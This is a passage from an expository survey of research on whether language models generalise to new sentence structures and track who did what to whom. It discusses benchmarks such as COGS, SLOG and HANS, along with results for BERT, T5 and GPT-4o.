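The language models also did badly on YAGS, a set of 2,093 sentences full of slang and loose grammar. Fine-tuned Phi-4 scored 53.3 and prompted GPT-4o scored 38.7, while SEMAFOR, a 2014 frame parser that modern systems usually beat, has a published score of 57.0. Devasier and colleagues list this as an area where language models still struggle, but they also give reasons to distrust the benchmark. YAGS uses frame elements that FrameNet doesn't define, and in a small sample of disagreements the researchers often preferred Phi-4's answer to the official one. For "how do u get rid of or cover up razor burn?", the official answer marks only "u", and they would also mark what the person wants to achieve. In another sentence the official answer mistakenly begins with the last two letters of "that", which no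 model could reproduce by understanding the sentence.

Faulty labels can therefore accumulate in a subset of unfamiliar text, as they can in a subset chosen for a model's errors, and make it a poor measurement. The result would have been much easier to interpret if Devasier and colleagues had relabelled a few hundred YAGS sentences and rescored both models on them. The comparison with SEMAFOR doesn't remove the problem, since an older parser could match the dataset's quirks more closely without capturing the meaning any better.

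These role-labelling scores all come from models released in 2024 or earlier. There seem to be no published scores for newer models on PB-Unseen, Challenge-SRL or the unseen frame elements. A current model with the dictionary entry in its prompt could well score much higher than CN-22 or Phi-4.

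## Artificial corpora and splits that leave out chosen structures

Researchers can separate novelty from difficulty by generating a corpus from a small grammar they wrote, then keeping an easy word or phrase out of one position in the training data and leaving the rest unchanged. *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) is the best-known English corpus of this kind.

### Known words and phrases in new positions

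In COGS, a model reads a sentence and writes its logical form, a formula that records who did what to whom. The logical form of "A hedgehog ate the cake" has four parts:

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `*cake(x_4)` | x_4 is the cake, and the asterisk marks a noun that has "the" |
| `hedgehog(x_1)` | x_1 is a hedgehog |
| `eat.agent(x_2, x_1)` | x_2 is an act of eating, and its agent is x_1 |
| `eat.theme(x_2, x_4)` | the theme of that act, which is the corpus's name for the patient, is x_4 |

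Each x stands for a participant or an event, and its number is the position of the matching word, counting from zero. In the full formula, a semicolon follows each noun that has "the", and AND joins the remaining parts.

In the training data, "hedgehog" only ever appears as a subject. The test includes "The baby liked the hedgehog", for which the answer is:

`*baby(x_1); *hedgehog(x_4); like.agent(x_2, x_1) AND like.theme(x_2, x_4)`

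The sentence pattern is familiar from other nouns, so this is lexical generalisation.

Other tests concern a whole type of phrase. In training, a noun followed by a prepositional phrase is always an object, as in "Noah ate the pizza in the oven":

`*pizza(x_3); *oven(x_6); eat.agent(x_1, Noah) AND eat.theme(x_1, x_3) AND pizza.nmod.in(x_3, x_6)`

The test puts such phrases in subject position, as in "The pizza in the oven burned":

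`*pizza(x_1); *oven(x_4); pizza.nmod.in(x_1, x_4) AND burn.theme(x_5, x_1)`

No training sentence has this structure, so the test requires structural generalisation. The other two structural cases involve nesting clauses within clauses, or prepositional phrases within prepositional phrases. The nesting is at most two levels deep in training sentences and three to twelve levels deep in test sentences.

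Kim and Linzen used a grammar to generate 24,000 training sentences and 3,000 in-distribution test sentences, then added a few single examples, such as one sentence with "hedgehog" as subject. A separate generalisation set has 1,000 sentences for each of 21 cases, and an answer counts as correct only if it matches the expected formula exactly.

Nine of the 21 cases concern argument structure. The table gives the share of correct answers for two networks that Kim and Linzen trained on COGS alone: a Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and an LSTM, an older design that processes a sentence one word at a time.

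| What changes between training and test | Seen in training | Tested | Transformer (2020) | LSTM (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active to passive | The crocodile blessed William | A muffin was blessed | 99% | 48% |
| Passive to active | The book was squeezed | The girl squeezed the strawberry | 61% | 49% |
| Dropped object to full object | Emily baked | The giraffe baked a cake | 61% | 60% |
| Theme as subject to theme as object | The glass shattered | Liam shattered the jigsaw | 38% | 26% |
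| "Give Ann a book" pattern to "give a book to Ann" pattern | The girl teleported Liam the cookie | Benjamin teleported the cake to Isabella | 45% | 75% |
| The reverse | Jane shipped the cake to John | Jane shipped John the cake | 58% | 79% |
| Agent to theme subject | The cobra helped a dog | The cobra froze | 69% | 56% |
| Theme to agent subject, verb that can drop its object | The hippo decomposed | The hippo painted | 45% | 87% |
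| Theme to agent subject, verb that never takes an object | The hippo decomposed | The hippo giggled | 50% | 87% |

The last three cases depend on the class of the verb. "The cobra froze" and "The cobra giggled" have the same surface structure, but the cobra undergoes the freezing and performs the giggling, so a model must use the verb to determine the subject's role.

On ordinary test sentences the Transformer scored 96% and the LSTM 99%. On the full generalisation set they scored 35% and 32%, and an LSTM that reads in both directions scored 16%. The generalisation scores had a standard deviation of six to eight points between runs that differed only in their random starting weights.

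The Transformer's average score varied widely by type of case. It was about 58% on the nine argument-structure cases, about 24% on the other nine lexical cases (most of which put a noun into a new role), and zero on the three structural cases. When Kim and Linzen supplied 100 examples of each tested word instead of one, the Transformer's overall score rose to 63%, but its score on the structural cases stayed at zero.

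Exact matching makes some failures look worse than they are. Of the LSTM's 2,591 errors on the active-to-passive case, all but seven had the right structure but a wrong verb, role or number. For "A balloon was blessed", one answer used "inflate" instead of "bless". COGS also tests only whether a model extends a pattern. It does not test whether a model that accepts "Emma donated the book to the museum" also accepts "Emma donated the museum the book", which English speakers reject.

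### Pretrained models on COGS

Kim and Linzen trained their networks only on the corpus. Yao and Koller (2022), in *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models*, fine-tuned BART and T5, which had already been trained on other English text. Both are sequence-to-sequence models, which take in one string and output another, token by token. The table compares them with two parsers, LeAR and the AM parser, that first predict a tree and then compute the meaning from it by fixed rules of combination.

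| System | Modified subject ("The pizza in the oven burned") | Deeper clauses | Deeper prepositional phrases | 18 lexical cases | All 21 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART (2020) | 0% | 0% | 12% | 91% | 79% |
| T5 (2020) | 0% | 0% | 9% | 97% | 83% |
| LeAR (2021) | 93% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| AM parser (2022) | 78% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 98% |

Since 18 of the 21 cases are lexical, a model that got every lexical case right and every structural case wrong would score 86%. T5's overall score of 83% is therefore possible with almost no structural generalisation.

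Yao and Koller blame the architecture for these failures, as do Weißenhorn, Yao and colleagues (2022) in *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers*. Their best evidence is the sentences with modified subjects. Sequence-to-sequence models are known to do worse on sentences longer than those in training, but these sentences are no longer, so length can't explain the errors. For "The baby on a tray in the house screamed", T5 made the baby the agent of the scream and the tray its theme. It followed the pattern of training sentences that have an object, though "scream" doesn't take one.

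BART and T5 also failed when they only had to tag each word's part of speech, a much simpler output than a logical form. Neither got any of the sentences with modified subjects entirely right, while a lookup table that gave every word its most common tag scored 92%. In the sentence about the baby, T5 tagged "on", which follows the first noun, as a verb.

But BART's internal encoding of a sentence did contain the relevant information. Yao and Koller trained a probe, which is a small classifier, to read roles from that encoding. It got every role right in 82% of sentences with modified subjects, compared with 25% when they gave it random vectors instead. Unlike BART, the probe had seen some sentences of this kind in training. They conclude that BART's decoder, the half that writes the output, does not use the information its encoder has captured.

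Results differed again for questions in plain English. On items such as "The cake on the table burned" with the question "What was burned?", T5 answered correctly every time and BART 99% of the time. A model can do this by copying everything to the left of the verb, so Yao and Koller wrote harder items in which agreement determines the structure. In "Oliver said that Noah discovers a boy and slept", the past tense shows that Oliver slept. T5 scored 16% on these items and 22% on a similar set that uses singular and plural agreement. But the harder items are difficult in themselves. A version of BART that only has to mark where the answer starts and ends scored 6% and 0%, and the one system that solved them had the correct tree as input.

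### What SLOG adds

Only three of the 21 cases in COGS are structural, so it tests structural generalisation narrowly. *SLOG* (Li, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023) extends it to 17 structural cases. The new ones mostly involve gaps (which the newspaper parsers also handled badly), modifiers in new places and different depths of nesting. For example, training questions can ask about the subject or object of a verb like "eat", while test questions ask about the gift or the receiver with a verb like "give".

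Pretrained models reached at most 40.6% on SLOG, while the AM parser reached 70.8%. The table shows some of the cases, which Wei (2026) reprints in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules*. LLaMA is Meta's 2023 model.

| Case | T5 (2020) | LLaMA (2023) | AM parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified subject: "The pizza in the oven burned" | 0.8% | 28.9% | 57.6% |
| Modified receiver: "Emma gave a cake to the cat on the mat" | 53.8% | 71.2% | 90.4% |
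| Subject with a relative clause: "A cake that Liam found was eaten" | 0.2% | 29.5% | 55.8% |
| Question about the gift: "What did Liam lend to Lucas?" | 98.5% | 8.6% | 29.4% |
| Question about the receiver: "Whom did a boy return a jacket to?" | 0.4% | 73.5% | 41.4% |
| Relative clause about the receiver: "the cat that Emma gave a cake to" | 0.0% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Question into an inner clause: "What did Liam notice that Benjamin ate?" | 24.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
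| Clauses nested 5 to 12 deep | 5.3% | 12.1% | 100% |
| All 17 cases | 40.6% | 40.1% | 70.8% |

T5 and LLaMA have nearly the same overall score but almost opposite results on the two kinds of question about giving. T5 probably treats the question word as the gift in every sentence, which is right for one kind and wrong for the other. If so, its 98.5% on the kind it gets right reflects this fixed reading more than any ability to interpret the construction. That score also depends on lenient marking. T5 scored 47.2% when only exact matches counted, and 98.5% when the scorer ignored the order of the formula's parts and the numbering of its variables.

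### Whether the test is fair

These results can also be evidence of flaws in the tests. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) review the competing explanations before offering their own.

One explanation is that the training data doesn't contain enough information to solve the task. In 2019, before COGS existed, Geiger and colleagues proposed a criterion for this. They imagine a simple learner that memorises the inputs and output of each step in building a meaning. A training set is fair if it includes every combination this learner will need. Two nouns with "the" have logical forms of the same shape, so a new noun in subject position meets the criterion. The structural cases don't meet it, because "the pizza in the oven" has a logical form of a different shape, and no training sentence has a subject with that shape.

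Jabbar and colleagues (2025) go further and call the modified-subject case ill-posed. They made a lexical case harder by removing the resemblance between the tested word and others in its class, and a structural case easier by adding some test sentences to the training data. They also found that pretrained language models, whose ordinary training text had included modified subjects, handled the COGS sentences easily.

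Moisio and colleagues reply that these experiments show that some cases are harder than others, not that the harder cases are ill-posed. They also note that Geiger and colleagues introduce their criterion as sufficient for fairness and then treat it as necessary. And people generalise in this way all the time, since readers can follow a sentence whose subject has a structure they have never met.

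The comparison with adult readers is weaker than it looks, because adults have years of experience with complicated subjects. Children would be a better comparison. In a corpus of speech to children that Kim and Linzen checked, prepositional phrases modified the subject of a statement only 13 times and the object more than 100 times. Children therefore hear a few modified subjects, and they also hear fragments such as "a disk from a game". The COGS training set contains no evidence against a language in which subjects never take such modifiers. A network's failure after training on it shows how the network generalizes by default, but doesn't show that it can't represent the structure.

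The results for pretrained models are hard to reconcile. Pretraining had also exposed T5 and BART to many modified subjects in ordinary English, but Yao and Koller found that the models got none right. T5's perfect score on the simple questions suggests that part of the difficulty is in writing the formulas, not in understanding the English, but this evidence is inconclusive because of the copying shortcut.

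Deeper nesting also makes a sentence longer, so its logical form needs variable numbers that may never have occurred in training. Moisio and colleagues consider the nesting cases practically impossible for that reason, and they regard the modified subject as the only proper structural test in COGS. Kim and Linzen had looked for answers with the right structure but wrong numbers, and these made up only 0.5% of the wrong answers. In 90% of the wrong answers, the model stopped writing too early.

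### Details of the logical forms

Wu, Manning and Potts (2023), in *ReCOGS*, looked for the cause in the notation. Because a modified noun is always an object in training, its variable is never very low-numbered, like x_1, and the formula for a modifier never comes first in the output. A network that has learned these regularities will avoid the correct answer for "The pizza in the oven burned", whatever it has learned about English.

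In one study, researchers changed the training data to remove the regularities. They inserted filler words such as "um", which shift the numbering of the words, and moved some objects to the front, as in "The box in the tent Emma was sold". Accuracy on modified subjects rose from 0% to 20.5%. They also added participial phrases, as in "A man painting the spaceship froze". Accuracy reached 24.7% when these phrases had their own symbol in the logical form and 82.7% when they shared the symbol for prepositional phrases.

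Moisio and colleagues object to the largest figure because, once "painting" has the same kind of meaning as "on" or "beside", the network has in effect been trained on prepositional phrases in subject position, which turns the structural case into a lexical one. They also tested whether word order explained the other gain. If it did, participle phrases in subjects alone should help just as much, since the tested phrases occur there. In their replication, accuracy rose to 32.0% when participle phrases, with a symbol of their own, appeared in both subjects and objects, but was 0.2% when they appeared only in subjects.

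Notation still matters in some cases. In a version of SLOG, Moisio and colleagues changed only the order of the formula's parts, not its meaning. For questions like "Whom did a boy return a jacket to?", the network gave the question word more than one role in 63.2% of answers with the original order and in 18.1% with the new one.

### Type diversity

Their own explanation is type diversity. A grammar builds each type of phrase with a set of rules, and the type diversity of a training set is the number of different rules it contains for a given type. "A cat" and "the mice" use the same noun-phrase rule, so they count once, while "a cat on a mat" uses a second rule. Adding noun phrases with adjectives raises the figure for noun phrases, but adding more nouns doesn't. Words count in the same way, so each different verb adds one to the figure for the type "verb".

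The original COGS has about 400 nouns but only three kinds of noun phrase: a common noun, a proper name, and a noun with a prepositional phrase. A network trained on it sees many examples showing that nouns are interchangeable, but hardly any showing that noun phrases are. This imbalance in the data would make structural generalisation look harder than lexical generalisation.

Moisio and colleagues trained small Transformers on versions of COGS with more kinds of noun phrase and tested them on modified subjects. Each row of the table includes the additions from the rows above it, and the scores are averages over 12 runs.

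| Training data | Example of what is new | Accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple noun phrases, prepositional phrases in objects only | a cat on a mat | 1.7% | 1.7 |
| + participle phrases in subjects | A dog eating a bone saw … | 6.2% | 4.3 |
| + participle phrases in objects | … saw a cat chasing a mouse | 16.8% | 8.5 |
| + adjectives | a big dog | 26.0% | 13.7 |
| + relative clauses | a mouse that walked | 55.4% | 18.2 |
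| + plurals | big dogs | 69.3% | 12.7 |
| + seven more verb tenses | a mouse that will walk | 73.3% | 10.2 |
| + two invented kinds of noun phrase | dogs a1 a bone | 92.4% | 1.9 |

The extra material made the training set larger, so to test whether size alone explained the improvement, they enlarged the original set by 60% with new words in the old patterns. That made no difference (1.7% against 2.1%). The tenses are a second check, because they add nothing to noun phrases. The four-point gain that came with them is well within the variation between runs. Results in neighbouring rows often overlap, but the overall trend is far too large to be noise. Getting past 90% takes two invented structures, as the natural ones stop at about 70%.

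To compare words and structures directly, they used SCAN, a 2018 dataset that pairs commands such as "jump opposite right" with sequences of actions. They held out one verb, one pattern for verb phrases and one pattern that reorders three verb phrases, leaving a single simple training example of each. They then added up to 90 invented verbs, up to 90 invented verb-phrase patterns and up to 16 reordering patterns, in 120 combinations of roughly equal size, and trained 14 networks on each. As the diversity of a type went from low to high, accuracy on that type's held-out item rose from around 0% to 3% to between 60% and 90%. The results were similar for words and structures.

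This parity is weaker evidence than it seems, because every structure in SCAN has its own signal word, such as "opposite". Learning a new structure there is therefore rather like learning a new word. Moisio and colleagues note that COGS differs in this respect. They also found that more diversity can lower accuracy. With 90 added verbs, accuracy on the held-out verb fell from 93% to 76% as they added verb-phrase patterns, because each pattern has fewer examples in a dataset of fixed size.

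Scores on SLOG were much harder to improve. All of Moisio and colleagues' changes to the notation and data together raised the average from 27.7% to 47.7%. The score for modified subjects rose from nearly zero to about 35%, but the score for subjects with relative clauses rose only from 0.0% to 1.8%. A lack of type diversity alone doesn't explain that low score, since the added noun phrases should have helped there too. The researchers expect the gap between generalizing to new words and to new structures to be small for models trained on real text, which has many more kinds of noun phrases, but they tested only small networks trained from scratch.

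### Grammars that distinguish left from right

Another approach is to build some grammar into the parser rather than rely only on type diversity in the data. The AM parser does this, and two 2026 papers by Zichao Wei examine where it falls short. Its rules for combining phrases ignore which side of the verb a phrase is on, so the network that labels the words has to use different labels for modifiers before and after the verb.

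*On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (Wei, 2026) replaces these rules with ones based on combinatory categorial grammar, in which a word's label determines what it combines with and on which side. A transitive verb takes an object on its right and then a subject on its left, and "beside a car" attaches to the noun before it, wherever that noun appears in the sentence. A frozen BERT encodes the sentence, a very small trained layer picks one of 26 labels for each word, and the remaining steps follow fixed rules.

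The new parser scored 75.9% on SLOG, against 70.8% for the AM parser with the same BERT. On modified subjects it scored 92.8% against 57.6%, and on relative clauses about a receiver 96.9% against 0%. It was better on all five cases that move a phrase to a new position, by an average of 29.9 points, and worse on all six nesting cases, by an average of 31.9. Replacing BERT with DeBERTa-v3-large, a stronger encoder, raised its overall score to 90.7%.

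Wei argues that direction is the cause because the gains occur where direction matters. This is reasonable but not conclusive, since the two parsers also differ in their training and in how they produce the final formula. Wei concedes that no experiment can remove direction from this grammar and leave the rest intact. The 90.7% also needs some caution because it is the best result from nine encoders. The other eight scored between 69.8% and 79.9%, including the smaller version of DeBERTa at 75.1%. Four of the 26 labels exist specifically for the relative clauses and questions in SLOG, so the design reflects some knowledge of the test.

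In the earlier of the two papers, Wei had trained a network to learn the rules of combination from the data, without any hand-written rules. It scored 67.3%. When Wei sorted the sentences from two cases with mixed results by grammatical pattern, the network got either all or none of each pattern right. Its 41.4% on questions with modified nouns combined 414 sentences that it always parsed correctly and 586 that it never did. A middling score on a category can thus hide complete success on some patterns and complete failure on others.

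Wei attributes the failures to a complete absence of questions and relative clauses from SLOG's training data, which appears to be a mistake. Wei assumes that SLOG uses the COGS training set, but Kim and Linzen's COGS set has 24,155 examples and SLOG's has 32,755. Moisio and colleagues also describe SLOG training questions such as "What did Emma eat?". The network therefore failed on some questions about objects even though it had seen others in training, and Wei's paper does not explain why.

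Training can also make a general model more sensitive to grammatical structure. In *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations*, Lindemann, Koller and Titov (2024) first trained T5 to rearrange the grammatical structure of sentences. Two versions of the method improved its accuracy on deeply nested relative clauses in SLOG by 8 and 14 points. Neither Wei nor Moisio and colleagues tested a current general-purpose language model, so the 2026 results are weak evidence of how such a model would perform on either corpus.

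### Measuring how far a test is from its training data

COGS and SLOG depend on a linguist's choice of what to leave out. Keysers and colleagues proposed an automatic alternative in 2020, with a dataset called CFQ that pairs questions with database queries. They split the data so that individual words and rules, the atoms, are about equally common in training and test, while combinations of them, the compounds, differ as much as possible. If a compound *k* makes up a share *p* of the compounds in training and *q* of those in the test, the compound divergence is

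$$D_C = 1-\sum_k p_k^{0.1}\,q_k^{0.9}$$

The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no compound in common. Because the exponent on *p* is small, whether a compound appears in training at all matters much more than how often it appears. Suppose the test consists of a single compound. If that compound makes up 1% of training, the divergence is 1 − 0.01^0.1, or about 0.37. If it never occurs in training, the divergence is 1.

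Keysers and colleagues found that accuracy fell steeply as compound divergence rose, and they took the measure to capture the main difficulty of compositional generalisation. In the SCAN experiments of Moisio and colleagues, accuracy instead rose with divergence, with correlations of 0.94 for the held-out verb, 0.96 for the verb phrase and 0.89 for the reordering pattern. Adding new patterns to the training data helped the networks to generalise, but it also diluted the patterns that the test uses, which raises the divergence. In the example, cutting the share of such a pattern from 1% to 0.1% raises the divergence from 0.37 to 0.50. A high divergence can therefore mean either that the test is unlike anything in training or that the training data is broad, and the number alone doesn't show which.

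In *Compositional Generalization in Dependency Parsing*, Goodwin, Reddy and colleagues (2021) applied the measure to syntax. A dependency parser links each word to the word that governs it, so it recovers subjects and objects without writing a query. The researchers worked out the correct trees for the CFQ questions and trained a strong 2020 parser on splits with different levels of compound divergence. Its accuracy fell as divergence rose, but much less than the accuracy of systems that had to produce the database query. Scores also differed between splits with the same divergence. The researchers traced most of the loss on the hardest splits to a few subtrees, which are small pieces of sentence structure. The parser handled many other new combinations well.

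## Sentences in which the participants are swapped

COGS and SLOG withhold a structure from training and then test it. A model can also fail on structures that appeared thousands of times in its training data, if a cruder rule usually gives the right answer. In natural language inference, one such rule is to answer that the second sentence (the hypothesis) follows from the first (the premise) if the premise contains every word of the hypothesis.

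"The doctor paid the actor" and "The actor paid the doctor" contain the same words, so any score that a model computes from the words alone is the same for both. Adding the order of the nouns isn't enough either, because a passive verb reverses the order without changing who paid whom. The table compares four premises with the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor".

| Premise | First noun | Does the hypothesis follow? |
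|---|---|---|
| The doctor paid the actor | doctor | Yes |
| The actor paid the doctor | actor | No |
| The actor was paid by the doctor | actor | Yes |
| The doctor was paid by the actor | doctor | No |

All four premises contain every word of the hypothesis, and either noun can come first whether the answer is yes or no. To answer correctly, a model has to combine the order of the nouns with the form of the verb.

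### HANS

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that the usual training data rewards the cruder rule that a hypothesis follows if all its words appear in the premise. In MNLI, a crowdsourced corpus with 392,702 training pairs, they counted 2,158 pairs that fit this rule and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks (premise "I don't care", hypothesis "I care"), so a model can get them right by detecting the negation. That leaves 128 pairs from which it could learn about word order.

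They then built HANS, a test set based on three rules that a model might learn from such data, each a special case of the one before it.

| Rule | What the model assumes | Premise and hypothesis on which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A sentence implies anything made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | A sentence implies any unbroken stretch of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" |
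| Constituent | A sentence implies any complete phrase or clause inside it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" |

Each rule has ten templates, five on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one, and a program filled each template 1,000 times. The template for the subject-object swap is "The N1 V the N2" with the hypothesis "The N2 V the N1". McCoy and colleagues chose nouns that could plausibly be the subject or the object of the verbs, because a model could judge a pair like "The student read the book" and "The book read the student" by plausibility alone. They used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in the required patterns. Since a swapped sentence need not contradict the original, they accepted both "contradiction" and "neutral" when a hypothesis doesn't follow.

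They trained four models on MNLI. The scores are percentages, and guessing would give 50 on any HANS column.

| Model | MNLI test set | Overlap pairs that follow | Overlap pairs that don't | Subject-object swaps | Passives that don't follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention (2016), which ignores word order | 72 | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ESIM (2017), which reads words in sequence | 77 | 98 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
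| SPINN (2016), which receives a parse tree | 67 | 96 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| BERT (2018) | 84 | 95 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

BERT got every passive right when the hypothesis followed from the premise and every one wrong when it didn't, so it must have answered "follows" each time. Guessing would score near 50%, so a score near zero means the model is consistently applying a wrong rule.

The sentences aren't trivial for people. On a sample of HANS, crowd workers scored 76% and three linguists scored 97%. The crowd workers' score excludes 105 of the 200 participants, whom the researchers discarded for missing an easy control question. The remaining workers did about equally well on pairs where the second sentence follows from the first (75%) and pairs where it doesn't (77%), so shared words did not mislead them.

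McCoy and colleagues mostly blame the training data. BERT does well on tests of subject-verb agreement, which require it to tell subjects from objects, and fine-tuning on MNLI is unlikely to have erased that ability. BERT had probably never learned that the distinction matters for inference.

### Retraining with whole categories withheld

To test whether better training data would help, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-style pairs to the training set, about 8% of its size. BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS with no loss on MNLI. Decomposable Attention, which has no access to word order, stayed at 26% on the overlap pairs where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. But the new pairs came from HANS's own templates, so BERT might only have memorised the templates. To check, the researchers ran five more experiments, each withholding six of the 30 categories from the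 extra data and testing on them.

The table gives BERT's results on the overlap categories that bear most on participants. The examples follow HANS's templates.

| Withheld category | Premise | Hypothesis | Follows? | MNLI only | With the other categories added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | The doctor paid the actor | The actor paid the doctor | No | 0% | 100% |
| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the lawyer saw the actor | The actor saw the lawyer | No | 25% | 97% |
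| Relative clause | The judge called the lawyer who the actor saw | The lawyer called the actor | No | 18% | 84% |
| Joined nouns | The judge saw the lawyer and the actor | The lawyer saw the actor | No | 39% | 8% |
| Passive | The doctor was paid by the actor | The doctor paid the actor | No | 0% | 0% |
| Passive | The actor was paid by the doctor | The doctor paid the actor | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| Object of a relative clause | The actor who the judge saw called the lawyer | The judge saw the actor | Yes | 98% | 20% |

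The two zeros for passives come from different runs. In one, the extra training data left out passive examples whose hypothesis doesn't follow from the premise but kept 1,000 whose hypothesis does, and BERT accepted all the withheld examples. In the other, the data left out the examples whose hypothesis does follow, and BERT rejected them all. In both runs, BERT seems to have learned to give passive premises a single label instead of learning how a passive assigns roles. But the data in each run made that shortcut perfectly reliable, so the zeros don't show that BERT is unable to learn passives.

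The perfect score on swaps is real transfer, but possibly of another crude rule. BERT may have learned to reject any hypothesis that reverses the nouns of an active premise. That rule would fit all the overlap pairs left in its training data, get every swap right and get every pair in the last row wrong. The same run also withheld the relative clauses in the last row, and BERT's accuracy on them fell from 98% to 20%. ESIM and SPINN show nearly the same combination, with 100% on swaps and 23% on the relative clauses.

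A test from outside HANS gives some evidence of broader learning. In 2018, Dasgupta and colleagues built pairs of comparisons, such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog" and the same sentence with the animals swapped. Training on the extra HANS-style data raised BERT's score from 28% to 73% on short pairs in which the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, but only from 26% to 33% on long ones.

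### A hundred runs of the same model

BERT's 0% score on swapped sentences came from one training run. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times from the same pretrained weights. The runs differed only in the random starting weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples.

| Test | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean |
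|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI development set | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| Subject-object swaps | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrases (overlap, doesn't follow) | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Passives that don't follow | 0% | 4% | 1% |

On MNLI the runs gave almost the same labels, with any two agreeing on 93.1% of them on average. On swaps they ranged from total failure to somewhat better than guessing, and a run's MNLI score did not predict how it would do. Failure on swaps was therefore typical but not universal, whereas no run got above 4% on passives.

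The standard deviation on swaps was 17 points, so the difference between two runs of the same method has a standard deviation of about 24 points. If a new training method beats an old one by 20 points on swaps, with one run each, that is very little evidence that the new method is better.

McCoy, Min and Linzen conjecture that many solutions fit the training data equally well, and that chance decides which one a training run reaches. Later work supports this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that runs that use grammar and runs that rely on overlap lie in separate basins, which are regions of low training error with higher error between them.

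In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT fine-tuned on MNLI scored 84.6% on MNLI but 9.5% on word-overlap pairs in which the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. A method that looks for shortcuts such as relying on word overlap, and trains the model to avoid them, raised the second score to 54.3% (standard deviation 19 points over three runs), which is roughly the level of guessing.

### Predicting a verb after reversed roles

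Inference scores depend heavily on what a model learned in fine-tuning, so Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, tested BERT without fine-tuning it. She gave it sentences with the last word missing and looked at the probabilities it assigned to possible endings. One of her test sets, ROLE-88, contains 88 sentences in pairs such as "the restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had ..." and "the restaurant owner forgot which waitress the customer had ...". The word "served" fits only the first sentence. "Customer" and "waitress" both come before the verb in each sentence, so only the grammar shows who did the serving.

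| Measure | BERT base (2018) | BERT large (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| People's favourite completion is among the model's top five guesses | 27.3% | 37.5% |
| The verb is more probable in the right order than in the reversed one | 75.0% | 86.4% |
| The same, by a margin of more than 0.01 | 31.8% | 43.2% |

BERT usually gave the verb a higher probability in the right order than in the reversed one, but often only slightly higher. Among people, the share who choose a given verb is 0.23 higher on average in the right order. In the waitress sentences, the difference was larger. BERT large gave "served" a probability 0.6 higher in the right order, but "served" was still its top prediction in the reversed one, so it distinguished the roles without producing a better verb. Ettinger concludes that the problem is less with word order than with knowledge of events, or of what the roles imply about them.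 Accuracy is also low partly because people don't agree much on the completions. On the sentences where they agreed most, BERT large's top five predictions included people's favourite 53% of the time.

People are a complicated standard for comparison because their response to swapped roles depends on how much time they have. When they fill in a blank at leisure, reversing the roles changes their answers. Chow and colleagues, who wrote these sentences for a 2016 experiment, measured readers' first response using the N400, an electrical response in the brain about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. The N400 is stronger when the word is unexpected, and "served" produced about the same N400 in both orders. Readers seem to first expect a verb that goes with waitresses and customers, and to take account of who is doing what slightly later. With time to think, they can work out the roles from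 grammar alone, as *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025) notes of "the chef was pushed by the painter", where either could have pushed the other.

A model that barely distinguishes the two orders might therefore resemble the early stage of human reading. Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024) tested this in *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, using three kinds of change for which human brain responses were already known. They measured the difference in a word's surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability, between the implausible and plausible versions of each sentence.

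| Change | Plausible | Implausible | People's first response | GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa (2018–2019) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the two nouns | which customer the waitress served | which waitress the customer served | Little difference | Small effect, none in the smallest GPT-2 |
| Change the verb's form | The hearty meal was devoured | The hearty meal was devouring | Little difference | Largest effect |
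| Replace one noun | which illustrator the author had hired | which readers the author had hired | Clear difference | Larger than for swaps |

The smallest GPT-2 resembles people on the first and third rows, but no model matches them on all three. The first two changes both put a participant in the wrong role, and people show the same weak early response to both. The models responded to the two changes quite differently. Lee and colleagues infer that models and people don't work out roles by the same process. Another explanation they raise seems sufficient. "Devoured" and "devouring" are separate items in a model's vocabulary, so a model can learn which of them tends to follow "meal was" without working out any roles, whereas in the swapped sentences the verb stays the same.

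Larger models did better on the swaps, and an analysis of attention weights suggested that even the smallest GPT-2 had found the right subject. A model's hidden states may keep track of the agent even if its predictions don't use that information. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026), for example, describes a readout from a model's internal states that follows the doctor's role across active and passive sentences.

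### Prompted models

Prompted models don't have to be trained on MNLI to do inference, so they need not share BERT's bias, and mostly they don't. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) asked GPT-4o (2024) whether each HANS hypothesis follows from its premise, and it scored 82%. Fine-tuned BERT averaged 52% over ten runs in the same study, and an earlier result for ChatGPT-3.5 was 75%. GPT-4o's score falls between those reported for crowd workers and linguists in 2019.

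The study gives no scores by category, so we can't tell which kinds of sentences account for GPT-4o's 82% on HANS. In half of the HANS pairs, the second sentence follows from the first. If GPT-4o got all of those right, it got 64% of the others. Its mistakes might be on swaps, or on sentences like "Before the actors presented the professors advised the manager", which also confuse human readers. There seem to be no published HANS scores for prompted models released in 2025 or 2026.

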